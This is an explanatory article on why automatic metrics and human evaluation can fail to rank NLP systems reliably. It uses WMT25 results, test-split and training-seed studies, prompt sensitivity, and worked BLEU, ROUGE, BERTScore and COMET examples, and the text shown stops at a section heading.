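# Why automatic metrics and human evaluation can fail to settle which NLP system performs better

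## What a claim that one system is better asserts

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for handling human language. Many of these programs produce text, for example by translating, summarising, answering questions, holding conversations or turning tables of data into sentences. Researchers who build a new system usually want to show that it performs better than an existing one. Most of these tasks have no single correct output, since a text can have many acceptable translations or summaries.

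Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020) say in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* that the ideal procedure is to show the outputs to people and collect their scores. This is slow and expensive, and a team that keeps making small changes to its system cannot wait days for ratings after each one. So the field relies heavily on automatic metrics, programs that score an output's quality without a human rater. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. Among the 2025 papers, 43% reported human evaluation and 46% used a judge model, a large language model prompted to score outputs or choose between them.

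### The parts of a comparison

To compare two systems, A and B, a researcher picks a set of items, each a unit of text such as a sentence, paragraph or document, and runs both systems on every item. A rater or a program then scores each output. Suppose that on three items A's outputs score 70, 85 and 60 and B's score 65, 88 and 50. The per-item differences are +5, −3 and +10, so A leads by 4 points on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is about 6.6 points.

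Scores for single outputs are item-level results. The two systems' averages over the whole test set, and the gap between those averages, are system-level results. A can be ahead at system level even if B does better on many items, as it does on the second item here.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) defines the quantity that the 4-point average estimates. Let *x* be an item from some population of texts, A(*x*) system A's output for it, and H(A(*x*)) a human rater's score for that output, which varies from one rating to the next. The true quality of A is the expected value of H(A(*x*)), or the average over infinitely many items and ratings. The true difference is A's true quality minus B's, and "A is better than B" means that this difference is above zero. Researchers cannot observe the true difference, so they estimate it from a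 finite number of items and rank the systems by the sign of the estimate.

The scores come from word-overlap metrics, trained metrics, judge models or human raters. Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU in translation and ROUGE in summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference, a text usually written by a person for comparison. Sai and colleagues use a French sentence about a best-loved fruit to show that a worse translation can have more overlap. One English version differs from the reference by a single word, which changes "most loved" to "most expensive". Another uses "favorite" and shares fewer words with the reference, but is the better translation. Trained metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. Judge models need only a prompt, not this training, and can work with or without a reference.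 *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, uses its judge both ways. Human raters often score outputs from 0 to 100, sometimes after marking the errors they find.

A metric can be good at ranking systems but poor at ranking different outputs for the same item, or the reverse. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers give many systems the same texts to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics with human ratings across 14 language pairs. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, tied for first place at ranking systems but was in the 18th rank group at ranking translations of the same item. YiSi-1, a metric that compares numerical representations of words, came first at item level but was in the fourth group at system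 level. A metric can rank systems well despite errors on single items because those errors partly cancel when averaged over a test set, provided they do not all favour the same system. A good record at ranking systems is therefore not enough reason to trust a metric's score for a single output.

### What the bare claim leaves out

The definition above specifies a population of texts, a group of raters and the question they are asked. Changing any of these changes the true difference between the systems, possibly reversing which one is better.

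A claim that one system is better depends first on the texts used, since a system that leads in one setting may not lead in another. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a human evaluation in which a system called Algharb scored 88.4 from English into Chinese and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and Algharb 73.3. Both results can hold because they concern different language pairs. Even within one language pair, evaluators have to choose how to average scores across texts. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes how Cohere tested its translation model on the WMT26 texts, weighting each document's score by the number of segments in the document so that every domain counted about equally. A user who translates mostly speech transcripts might want different weights.

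A claim that one system is better also involves a quality criterion, the property that the score is supposed to measure. Cohere had a judge model score translations separately for adequacy (whether they carry the meaning) and fluency (whether they read well), then averaged the two. A system with 90 for adequacy and 70 for fluency therefore ties with one that has 80 for both, though a hospital or a publisher would have reason to prefer one of them. Summarisation has the same problem. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites an analysis of summaries from 2004 in which raters' scores for language quality and for coverage of the source showed almost no correlation. Other tasks have their own criteria. Sai and colleagues point out that a generated question must be answerable and that a booking assistant must complete the booking.

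A small re-examination of WMT25's English–Serbian translations shows that an 11-point lead can depend as much on the evaluation criterion as on the systems. In the official ratings, GPT-4.1 scored 92.5 and a system called GemTrans scored 81.5. A translation researcher then marked errors and unusually idiomatic passages in 40 documents. GemTrans made many errors, but 5.67% of its words were in idiomatic passages, a higher share than in the human translation. The share for GPT-4.1 was roughly 1% or less. When idiomatic words counted for a system and erroneous words against it, the two systems ranked next to each other. This is one annotator's work on one language pair, so it is limited evidence about GemTrans in general.

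Most papers don't state the criterion. In a sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that only 21–36% of mentions of an automatic metric included a statement of what the metric was meant to measure.

Whether one system is better also depends on whose judgement counts. Wei and Jia note that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently, partly because linguists are more sensitive to linguistic detail. Averaging scores from more crowdworkers gives a better estimate of crowdworkers' judgement, which may differ from that of linguists.

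Finally, the claim needs to specify the smallest difference that matters. Two distinct systems almost never have exactly equal true quality, so we can assume that one is better by some amount without running a study. It is more useful to ask whether the difference is large enough to justify the better system's price or the trouble of switching. Wei and Jia argue that knowing a tiny difference exists may not be productive, but that many research techniques bring small gains, and a field that cannot detect small gains cannot tell which techniques work. They note that the top five Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were within 3 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Whether 3 points is a lot depends on what a user would notice, which a statistical test cannot determine.

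### Bias and variance

An estimate can miss the true difference because of random error or bias, as two kitchen scales can illustrate. Loaf A weighs 500 grams and loaf B weighs 510. On the first scale, each reading may be 40 grams too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero. Weighing each loaf once may well put them in the wrong order, while averaging several hundred weighings of each will almost certainly put them in the right one. The second scale has no random error but adds 20 grams to anything in a tin. Loaf A is in a tin, so this scale shows it as heavier, at 520 grams to 510, however many times the loaves are weighed.

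The jittery scale has high variance, which means its estimates spread widely over repeated samples, though the spread shrinks as the sample grows. The steady scale has a bias, an error that pushes the estimate in one direction and does not shrink with repeated weighing. An error can change which loaf appears heavier only if it affects the two loaves unequally. If both sat in tins, the extra 20 grams would cancel out.

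Wei and Jia treat human ratings as noisy and automatic metrics as consistent but possibly biased. A metric can therefore order two systems more reliably than people can if its bias is small and there are few raters. In their data on translation systems from 2016 to 2019, the metric BERTScore was about as accurate at ordering pairs of systems as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system. The results were much worse for summarisation, where ROUGE disagreed with the human order on about 30% of system pairs. Nearly all of that error was bias, so a larger test set would not have helped. These metrics are old now, but the reasoning applies to any score.

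Human ratings are unbiased in this analysis because Wei and Jia define true quality as the average human rating. They acknowledge this and add that true quality in this sense is not fixed, since asking raters about grammaticality in one early edition of WMT produced a different ranking from asking them about adequacy.

### Three ways to fail

The most familiar failure is too much noise. At WMT25, human raters gave four English–Italian systems scores between 78.7 and 79.4, and because the organisers' significance test could not separate them, all four share ranks 1 to 4. They may not be equally good, since a study with different raters or items might be able to order them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems, seven of which WMT's ratings had left in one undecided group. It had people rate a sample of the same translations again under two other set-ups,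 and obtained six distinct groups under one and seven under the other. The additional distinctions are not necessarily correct, because a procedure with a consistent bias would also separate systems clearly.

A biased measure can clearly favour one system and still be wrong. WMT25's automatic ranking put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. From English into Japanese, however, human raters gave it 79.9 points, placing it in the range of ranks 8 to 12, while Mistral Medium, well behind it in the automatic ranking, scored 84.8. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this happened because Shy's developers had trained it to score well on metrics closely related to those used in the ranking. Shy was still the best of the smaller, open systems in ten language pairs, but the metrics overstated its lead. More test items would have made that overstated estimate more precise without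 correcting it. Months earlier, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. The organisers also used these scores to choose which systems human raters would evaluate. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad outliers.

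Human raters can be biased too. Serbian readers move easily between the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, but some WMT25 raters marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. The scores they then gave ranged from 10 to 90 points. Kocmi and colleagues think this may have deprived two systems of places they deserved.

The remaining failure is to measure the wrong thing. From English into Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT again had the best possible automatic rank, 1.0, and GPT-4.1 had 6.7. Human raters gave GPT-4.1 77.0 points out of 100 and Shy 3.2. Noise cannot explain so large a gap, and the raters agreed almost perfectly. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety, and that metrics given no label for the target language would probably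 fail to detect the error. Such a translation can be accurate and fluent and still fail the task. The automatic ranking may still be right for a reader who would accept any variety of Arabic.

A wrong target is also a bias in the statistical sense, and the Egyptian case probably combines it with the lean from Shy's training. The two are still worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Researchers can address a lean by correcting for it or by using a measure that favours neither system. If the target is wrong, even such a measure tests a different claim, so they have to change the measure or the claim.

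Reference-based metrics are especially vulnerable to this because they measure similarity to a particular text. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and then with corrupted ones. When the corruption swapped named entities, the metrics chrF and BERTScore reversed 8 of the 36 system pairs, although the translations had not changed. Five of the seven kinds of corruption reversed at most two pairs, so ordinary flaws in references do not necessarily disrupt a ranking.

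*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) applies to NLP two checks that social scientists have long used to detect when a measure captures the wrong thing. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same concept correlate. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not correlate with things it should be unrelated to. A measure of factual correctness fails the discriminant check if it rises whenever summaries get longer, whether or not they get more accurate.

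### A constructed example

The systems and figures below are invented. Systems A and B each produced an output for the same 2,000 items. An automatic metric scored all the outputs, and people rated, from 0 to 100, both systems' outputs for 100 of the items.

| Evidence | Items | A's average lead | Standard deviation of per-item differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | 2,000 | 0.8 points | 12 points |
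| Human ratings | 100 | 2.0 points | 20 points |

Is A better than B?

A leads on both the metric and the human ratings, which is somewhat reassuring, but both leads are small relative to the spread of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, B has the higher score on about 47 items in every 100 according to the metric, and on about 46 according to the raters. A point on the metric's scale need not correspond to a point on the raters', so the leads of 0.8 and 2.0 can't be compared directly. The metric covers twenty times as many items, but it may be biased towards A. The raters may have judged fluency when the buyer cares about accuracy, and nobody has yet said how many points would make that buyer switch from B to A.

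## Choosing the test items, prompts and runs

Before scoring any output, researchers choose the test texts, the wording of the prompt and the trained copy of each system. Other reasonable choices can reverse the ranking of two systems, even if every score is accurate. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with one correct answer per item, where scoring is simple.

### Test splits

To train and test a system, researchers divide a collection of texts into a training set and a test set, which they use only at the end. For many tasks, researchers have used the same division, called the standard split, for years to keep published scores comparable.

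Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested how much a ranking depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. They collected part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Each had claimed the best score of its time on the same standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Six still ran, and on the standard split they ranked in the same order as in the published results. Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits of the same sentences and retrained every tagger on each.

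Four of the five differences between neighbours in the ranking held up on at least 19 of the 20 splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over the LAPOS tagger. On the standard split, Stanford labelled 97.35% of words correctly and LAPOS 97.22%, a statistically significant difference (one that chance alone would rarely produce). On the random splits, Stanford's lead was significant only once, and LAPOS scored higher twice. On a re-annotated subset of the data, LAPOS scored higher on 14 of the 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter significance threshold to allow for making 20 comparisons, which explains some of the lost significance. The threshold doesn't affect which tagger scored higher, so it can't explain those 14 results. They concluded that Stanford's lead was specific to the standard split, and recommended random splits.

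Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too easy as well. A random split can put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets, so the test set resembles the training set more than new text would. They compared random splits with fresh samples of similar text, such as articles from another news source or tweets from the following day. Scores were lower on the fresh samples in all seven tasks. In one task, detecting whether someone has swapped two adjacent words, the system made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits but only 45% fewer on new text.

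The choice of test data also affected which system scored higher. When Søgaard and colleagues removed a tagger's CRF layer, which makes the tagger take neighbouring labels into account, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. They acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagging results, though not those on the other tasks.

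Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed repeating the comparison over several datasets to estimate the chance that one system beats the other. Søgaard and colleagues objected that this works only if the datasets represent the texts that matter. Their objection seems right if the claim is about new text. Random splits can show that a ranking depends on a particular set of sentences, but they can't show how the systems would do on text from elsewhere. Independent test sets can show this, and they also suit large language models, which an evaluator can rarely retrain.

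### Training runs

Training a neural network involves random numbers, which set its starting state and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines them, so a new seed gives a different trained copy of the same system. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, found that changing the seed was enough to reverse a published result. They reran two teams' systems for finding names in text, changing only the seed. The scores below are F1 percentages, which combine the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

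| System | Published score | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

Ma and Hovy reported a significant improvement over Lample's system, but none of the 86 reruns of their system reached the published score, and Lample's system had the higher median, by 0.17 points. If the scores follow bell curves around these medians, with the spreads that Reimers and Gurevych measured, comparing one run of each system would rank them wrongly about 28% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each would cut this to about 4%. More test items would not remove this error, because models trained in different runs of the same system differ in quality.

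Researchers often train several copies and keep the one with the best score on a development set, a third set of texts reserved for such decisions. This didn't help much here, since the copy of Lample's system with the best development score reached 90.31 on the test set, while the copy with the second-best development score reached 91.00.

These networks were tiny by today's standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models. Training luck matters when a researcher claims that one training method is better than another, but not when a buyer is choosing between two released models, because the buyer gets those exact copies.

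A released model usually picks each next word partly by chance. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues switched off this randomness in the language models they ran by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero. This makes the outputs more repeatable, but a user with other settings may get different ones.

### Prompt wording

An evaluator of language models also has to write the instruction. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, collected about 200 paraphrases of the instruction for each of 25 tasks and checked them by hand. They ran up to 16 models with every paraphrase, on 100 items each time, and measured how far the paraphrases agreed on the ranking of the models. Their measure was Kendall's W:

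W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here *m* is the number of prompts, *n* is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks across the prompts, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every prompt gives the same ranking and 0 if every model has the same rank sum. Suppose the ranks of three models are 1, 2, 3 with one prompt and 1, 3, 2 with another. The rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so W = 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75.

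Kendall's W, which measures how closely model rankings agree across prompts (1 is full agreement), ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one prompt and ninth with another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a prompt lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

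The set-up probably causes some of this instability. With 100 items per prompt, chance could affect the results. The T0pp example also comes from the pair of prompts that agreed least. On the harder tasks, an answer had to match the expected text exactly, so a model could lose points for a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using many prompts and choosing how to combine the scores according to the purpose. A company that will write one good prompt for its product should compare each model's best score, while a developer whose users will phrase requests in many ways should compare averages. How the scores are combined can matter as much as which prompts are used. On the simple word tasks, two families of models were about equal on their best prompts, but one scored lower on average because it did badly with many paraphrases.

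The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. More recent evidence is less direct, but it suggests that wording still matters unless developers train for it. *North Small Translate* reports that training Cohere's translation model on fixed instructions made it overfit to their phrasing, so the team switched to thousands of variants. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues gave all the language models they ran the same generic prompt, and warned that this might disadvantage models tuned to specific translation instructions. For 2026, WMT planned to include extra instructions in each test item, for example on formality or terminology, and to count ignoring them as a translation error.

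Models given identical prompts can still run under different conditions. At WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its reasoning mode on, while the organisers turned off Qwen3-235B's to avoid errors in collecting its outputs. The results therefore compare the two models in those particular modes, and the organisers say it is unclear how much reasoning contributed to Gemini's results.

### Easy items hide differences

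A text that both systems translate almost perfectly does little to show which is better. Suppose A and B are equally good on the easy 90% of texts, and A is 10 points better on the difficult 10%. On 100 ordinary texts, A's average lead is about 1 point. If random rating error in the difference on each text has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 100 texts has an error of about 1 point, as large as the lead. On 100 difficult texts, the lead would be 10 points and the error would still be about 1.

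Translation test sets have moved towards the first situation as systems have improved. Cohere had people check one strong system's translations of texts from two years, and they found at least one major error in 15.8% of WMT24 segments and 24.0% of WMT26 segments. The annotators and some details of the procedure differed between the two checks, and the newer texts were not harder in every language. In Korean, the share of segments with a major error fell from 29.9% to 19.3%. *North Small Translate* adds that as real errors become rare, a metric's bias towards certain words accounts for more of the difference in scores.

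WMT25's organisers responded by selecting difficult texts. They scored every paragraph with a neural network that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They then averaged the scores for each document, kept the hardest documents and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they discarded 90% of the candidate texts before the manual check. They applied the method to news, speech and social media posts, but had too little literary text to choose from.

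The scores were widely spread. The best system usually scored 90 or more, while mid-ranked systems often scored 60 or below. Without ratings of randomly chosen texts, it is hard to know how much of this spread came from the selection. A rough comparison with the literary texts doesn't favour the method. From English into Italian, the systems' scores spanned 61.5 points on the literary texts and 29.0 on news. Into Ukrainian, the ranges were 17.3 and 9.0. But the English literary texts were two chapters of a single story, so a system that handled its style badly could lose points throughout. A difficult text can also separate systems only if it is difficult for some and not others.

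### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, expresses this idea mathematically. In a common version, the probability that a system with ability θ gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises with ability. Take system A with ability 1 and system B with ability 0.5.

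| Item | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | A's chance | B's chance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −3 | 1 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 1.1 |
| Well matched | 0.75 | 1 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 12.4 |
| Well matched, sharper | 0.75 | 2 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| Very hard | 5 | 1 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 |

In a two-parameter logistic model, the information an item gives about a system's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of success and a is how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones. This is greatest when P is one half, so very hard items are as unhelpful as very easy ones. WMT25's translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, came close to the hard extreme. The best system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6.

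An evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* from the results of many earlier systems, then choose the items that give the most information about the systems being compared. But the estimates go out of date as systems improve, and the model uses a single ability, θ, to explain all of a system's results. If A is better at news and B at conversation, no single value of θ describes either of them.

From the texts that all systems had translated, WMT25's organisers sent human raters the half with the most varied translations, measured by overlap in short character sequences. This avoids paying people to rate near-identical outputs. However, two translations can share few words and be equally good, or differ in one word that ruins the meaning. *TACTICS* (2026) instead samples texts to cover the kinds of problem listed in a style guide.

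All of these methods change the population of texts that the result describes. Suppose 80% of a company's texts are easy and 20% are hard, and system A leads by 1 point on the easy texts while system B leads by 3 on the hard ones. Averaged over all the company's texts, A leads by 0.2 points, but a test made only of hard texts puts B ahead by 3. The evaluator could draw half the test items from each group and restore the original proportions by weighting each easy item by 1.6 and each hard item by 0.4. If the evaluator has kept only the hardest documents, no weighting can recover the result for ordinary text, because the test contains no easy items to weight.

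Selecting items based on one system's mistakes is also risky. A test built from texts that A translated badly will make A look worse than it is. WMT25 avoided this particular bias by predicting difficulty from the source text.

### Test-set leakage

If test texts or their reference translations were in a system's training data, the system may reproduce answers it has memorised. This can change the order of two systems if one benefits more than the other. WMT guards against this mainly by using recent texts. For 2025, it took news from that February and an English story published in April. The two Japanese stories were less protected, because they date from 1938 and 1942 and had only recently appeared in an online archive. Cohere tested its 2026 model on texts that WMT released after the model was finished. Once a test set is public, later systems can train on it, so an old set may favour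 the newer of two systems.

### When the mix of items decides

Consider two invented systems with these average scores.

| Texts | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| Conversation | 70 | 76 | −6 |

If news makes up a share *w* of the test, A's overall lead is 4*w* − 6(1 − *w*), or 10*w* − 6, points. A therefore wins only if news makes up more than 60% of the test. It leads B by 1 point when the share is 70% and trails by 1 point when the share is 50%.

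The mix can depend on whether segments or documents get equal weight. WMT25's English texts included 94 news segments from 14 articles and 62 speech segments from 62 clips. If the clips stand in for conversation, giving each segment equal weight makes news 60% of the mix, and A and B tie. Giving each article or clip equal weight makes news 18%, and B leads by about 4 points.

Something similar happened with two of the four English–Italian systems that shared the top ranks in WMT25's human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.1 by 86.1 to 73.9 on news, but GPT-4.1 led by 87.0 to 74.4 on the literary texts, where the result is again based on one story.

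### What to fix and what to vary

Before seeing any scores, a researcher should decide which texts the claim covers, how much each kind counts and how to select the items. They should also decide how many training runs to do, how to combine prompts, which settings to use for things like temperature and reasoning, and how to treat failed outputs. Otherwise they can easily keep trying until the preferred system wins. With the spread that Reimers and Gurevych measured for Ma and Hovy's system, the best of ten runs would beat the average run by about 0.37 points, more than the 0.27-point lead in the original publications.

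An evaluation should vary whatever will vary in use, or whatever the claim is supposed to hold across. For most comparisons this means several prompts and texts from more than one source, and for a claim about a training method it also means several training runs. Evaluators should give both systems the same prompts and texts, and report the results for each kind of text as well as the average. They can vary the prompt without adding outputs to score by assigning each item one prompt at random from a prepared list and using it for both systems. The average then covers many wordings.

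## Computing automatic scores that can be compared

A program scores the outputs of both systems. Most metrics have several versions under the same name, with settings that the user can change. Two versions can give the same outputs different scores, and the difference is often as large as the lead that a paper reports for one system over another.

### BLEU

BLEU compares outputs with one or more references. It splits each text into tokens, mostly words and punctuation marks, and lists the n-grams, which are sequences of *n* neighbouring tokens. An output's n-gram precision is the share of its n-grams that also occur in a reference. A system could inflate this share by repeating a phrase from a reference. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) explains that BLEU prevents this by clipping the count, so that an n-gram counts at most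 as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. If the output is "the the the the" and the only reference contains "the" twice, the precision for single tokens is 2/4 instead of 4/4.

In its usual form, with n-grams of one to four tokens, the score is

pₙ = clipped n-gram matches in all outputs / n-grams in all outputs

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

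where *c* is the total length of the outputs and *r* that of the references. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU adds up matches over the whole test set before dividing, so it is not an average of item scores. Suppose one output matches on 9 of its 10 words and another on 10 of its 40. Pooling them gives a precision of 19/50, or 38%, while averaging their separate precisions gives 57.5%. Pooling also lets one broken output sharply lower the whole score. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reports that replacing a single sentence in a Japanese–English system's output with one token repeated 10,000 times lowered BLEU from 25.5 to 18.7.

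### One sentence under two tokenisations

In this invented example, the reference is "The city council approved a long-term plan for the river." System A's output differs only in writing "long term" without the hyphen. System B keeps the hyphen but writes "lake" instead of "river". Both tokenisers below treat the full stop as a token, but one keeps "long-term" whole and the other splits it into "long" and "term".

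| Output and tokenisation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hyphenated word kept whole | 10/12 | 8/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 63.4 |
| A, hyphenated word split | 12/12 | 11/11 | 10/10 | 9/9 | 100.0 |
| B, hyphenated word kept whole | 10/11 | 8/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 80.7 |
| B, hyphenated word split | 11/12 | 9/11 | 8/10 | 7/9 | 82.7 |

The brevity penalty is 1 throughout because neither output is shorter than the reference. When the hyphenated word is kept whole, A's missing hyphen stops every n-gram that crosses it from matching, and B scores higher despite naming the wrong body of water. Splitting the word raises A's score by 36.6 points and puts it ahead, although its output has not changed. Such effects are diluted over thousands of sentences in real test sets, but they may not cancel out if one system regularly writes compounds differently from the reference.

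### ROUGE

ROUGE, the usual overlap metric in summarisation, has several variants. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines ROUGE-N as the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the references. This makes it a measure of recall, or how much of the reference the summary covers, whereas BLEU measures precision. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has L words, the reference *m* and the output *n*, then

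R = L/m,  P = L/n,  F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

and β sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the output is "police kill the gunman". Three of the four words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.75. If the program first reduces words to their stems, "killed" becomes "kill" and the score is 1. If it instead removes common words such as "the", two of the three remaining words match and the score is 0.67. Lin tested ROUGE all three ways, so none of these scores is a mistake.

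The choice of β can change which system wins. Suppose the reference has 10 words. Summary A has 20 words, 8 of them in the shared sequence, and summary B has 10 words, 7 of them shared. In the yearly summarisation evaluations for which Lin built ROUGE, β was so large that only recall counted. Under that setting A leads by 0.80 to 0.70, but with β = 1, B leads by 0.70 to 0.53. For summaries of several sentences, Lin also defines a version of ROUGE-L that compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the summary and merges the matches. A program that treats the summary as one long sequence can get a different score.

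### BERTScore

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) can give credit for synonyms, which word-overlap metrics miss. It runs the system's output and the reference text through a neural network such as BERT, which turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. It then measures the similarity of each output token to each reference token as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

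It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. Recall is the average similarity between the reference tokens and their matches, precision is the same average for the output tokens, and the final score is F = 2PR/(P + R). For example, the reference might be "cheap flights" and the output "inexpensive flights today", with invented similarities of 0.80 between "cheap" and "inexpensive", 0.96 between the two uses of "flights", and 0.40 between "today" and its closest match. Recall is then (0.80 + 0.96)/2 = 0.88, precision is (0.80 + 0.96 + 0.40)/3 = 0.72, and F is 0.79.

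These scores depend on which network produces the embeddings and which of its layers they come from. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve networks and chose the best layer of each using older translation data. Users can also give rare words more weight. These weights are based on how often each word occurs in the test set's references, so they change with the test set.

Raw BERTScore values tend to fall in a narrow range, so the metric has an option to rescale them. It subtracts a baseline *b*, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divides by 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.60. Rescaling both systems' scores cannot change their order, but a reader who compares one paper's raw score with another's rescaled score will see a large gap even if the raw scores are equal.

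### COMET and MetricX

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a COMET model is built. Developers start with a language model already trained on text in many languages and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on past WMT translations to predict the score a human rater gave each translation, using the source text, the translation and the reference. Some versions leave out the reference. To evaluate a new system, the program predicts a score for each item and averages the predictions. Zouhar and colleagues expect many of COMET's problems to apply to MetricX, another family of trained metrics.

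COMET scores come from a trained model rather than a fixed formula, so their meaning depends on which version of the model, called a checkpoint, produced them and on the ratings used to train it. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings, its average score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A score of 0.80 therefore need not mean the same quality in two language pairs, and an average over many pairs can hide the difference.

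Changing the references also changes the scores. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced WMT's English–German references with heavily paraphrased ones, COMET scores dropped sharply, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Scores computed with different references therefore can't be used to compare systems, though either set would have worked if used for every system.

### How much the set-up changes a score

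In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured the effect of tokenisation on BLEU. He scored one WMT system in twelve translation directions, processing the outputs and references in three common ways. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8, more than many papers claim as an improvement. From German into English, for example, the score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, and ignoring capital letters could raise it to 34.2.

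The effects are larger in tasks whose texts look less like ordinary prose. In sign language translation, a standard tokeniser breaks symbols such as "$" off glosses, the written labels for signs, which creates many trivial matches and inflates the score (*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, 2022). Researchers working on programs that write comments for code use several variants of BLEU. In *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), changing the tokenisation moved one example's score by more than 15 points under one variant and by nearly 40 under another.

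Neural metrics have a similar problem with software versions. Zouhar and colleagues ran the same COMET checkpoint under two versions of the COMET package. A user with Python 3.7 would get the older version even after asking for an upgrade.

| What changed, with the outputs the same | Score in one set-up | Score in the other |
|---|---|---|
| One or two references, English–Finnish (Post) | 22.04 BLEU | 25.25 BLEU |
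| No added processing, or normalised punctuation with aggressive tokenisation, Chinese–English (Marie and colleagues) | 36.6 BLEU | 39.5 BLEU |
| Internal tokenisation off or on, sign-language glosses (*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*) | 10.18 BLEU | 25.61 BLEU |
| COMET package 1.1.2 or 2.2.2, English–German (Zouhar and colleagues) | 0.796 | 0.837 |
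| COMET package 1.1.2 or 2.2.2, English–Chinese (Zouhar and colleagues) | 0.911 | 0.862 |

The newer COMET package raised the English–German score and lowered the English–Chinese one, so a reader can't convert old scores to new ones by adding a constant.

Shifting every system's score equally doesn't change their ranking, but some settings affect systems unequally and can change it. To save computing time, users can run a neural metric with less precise numbers. Zouhar and colleagues found that halving the precision from 32 to 16 bits made no meaningful difference. Going down to 8 bits raised the English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs in the same order as human ratings fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

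### Copied scores

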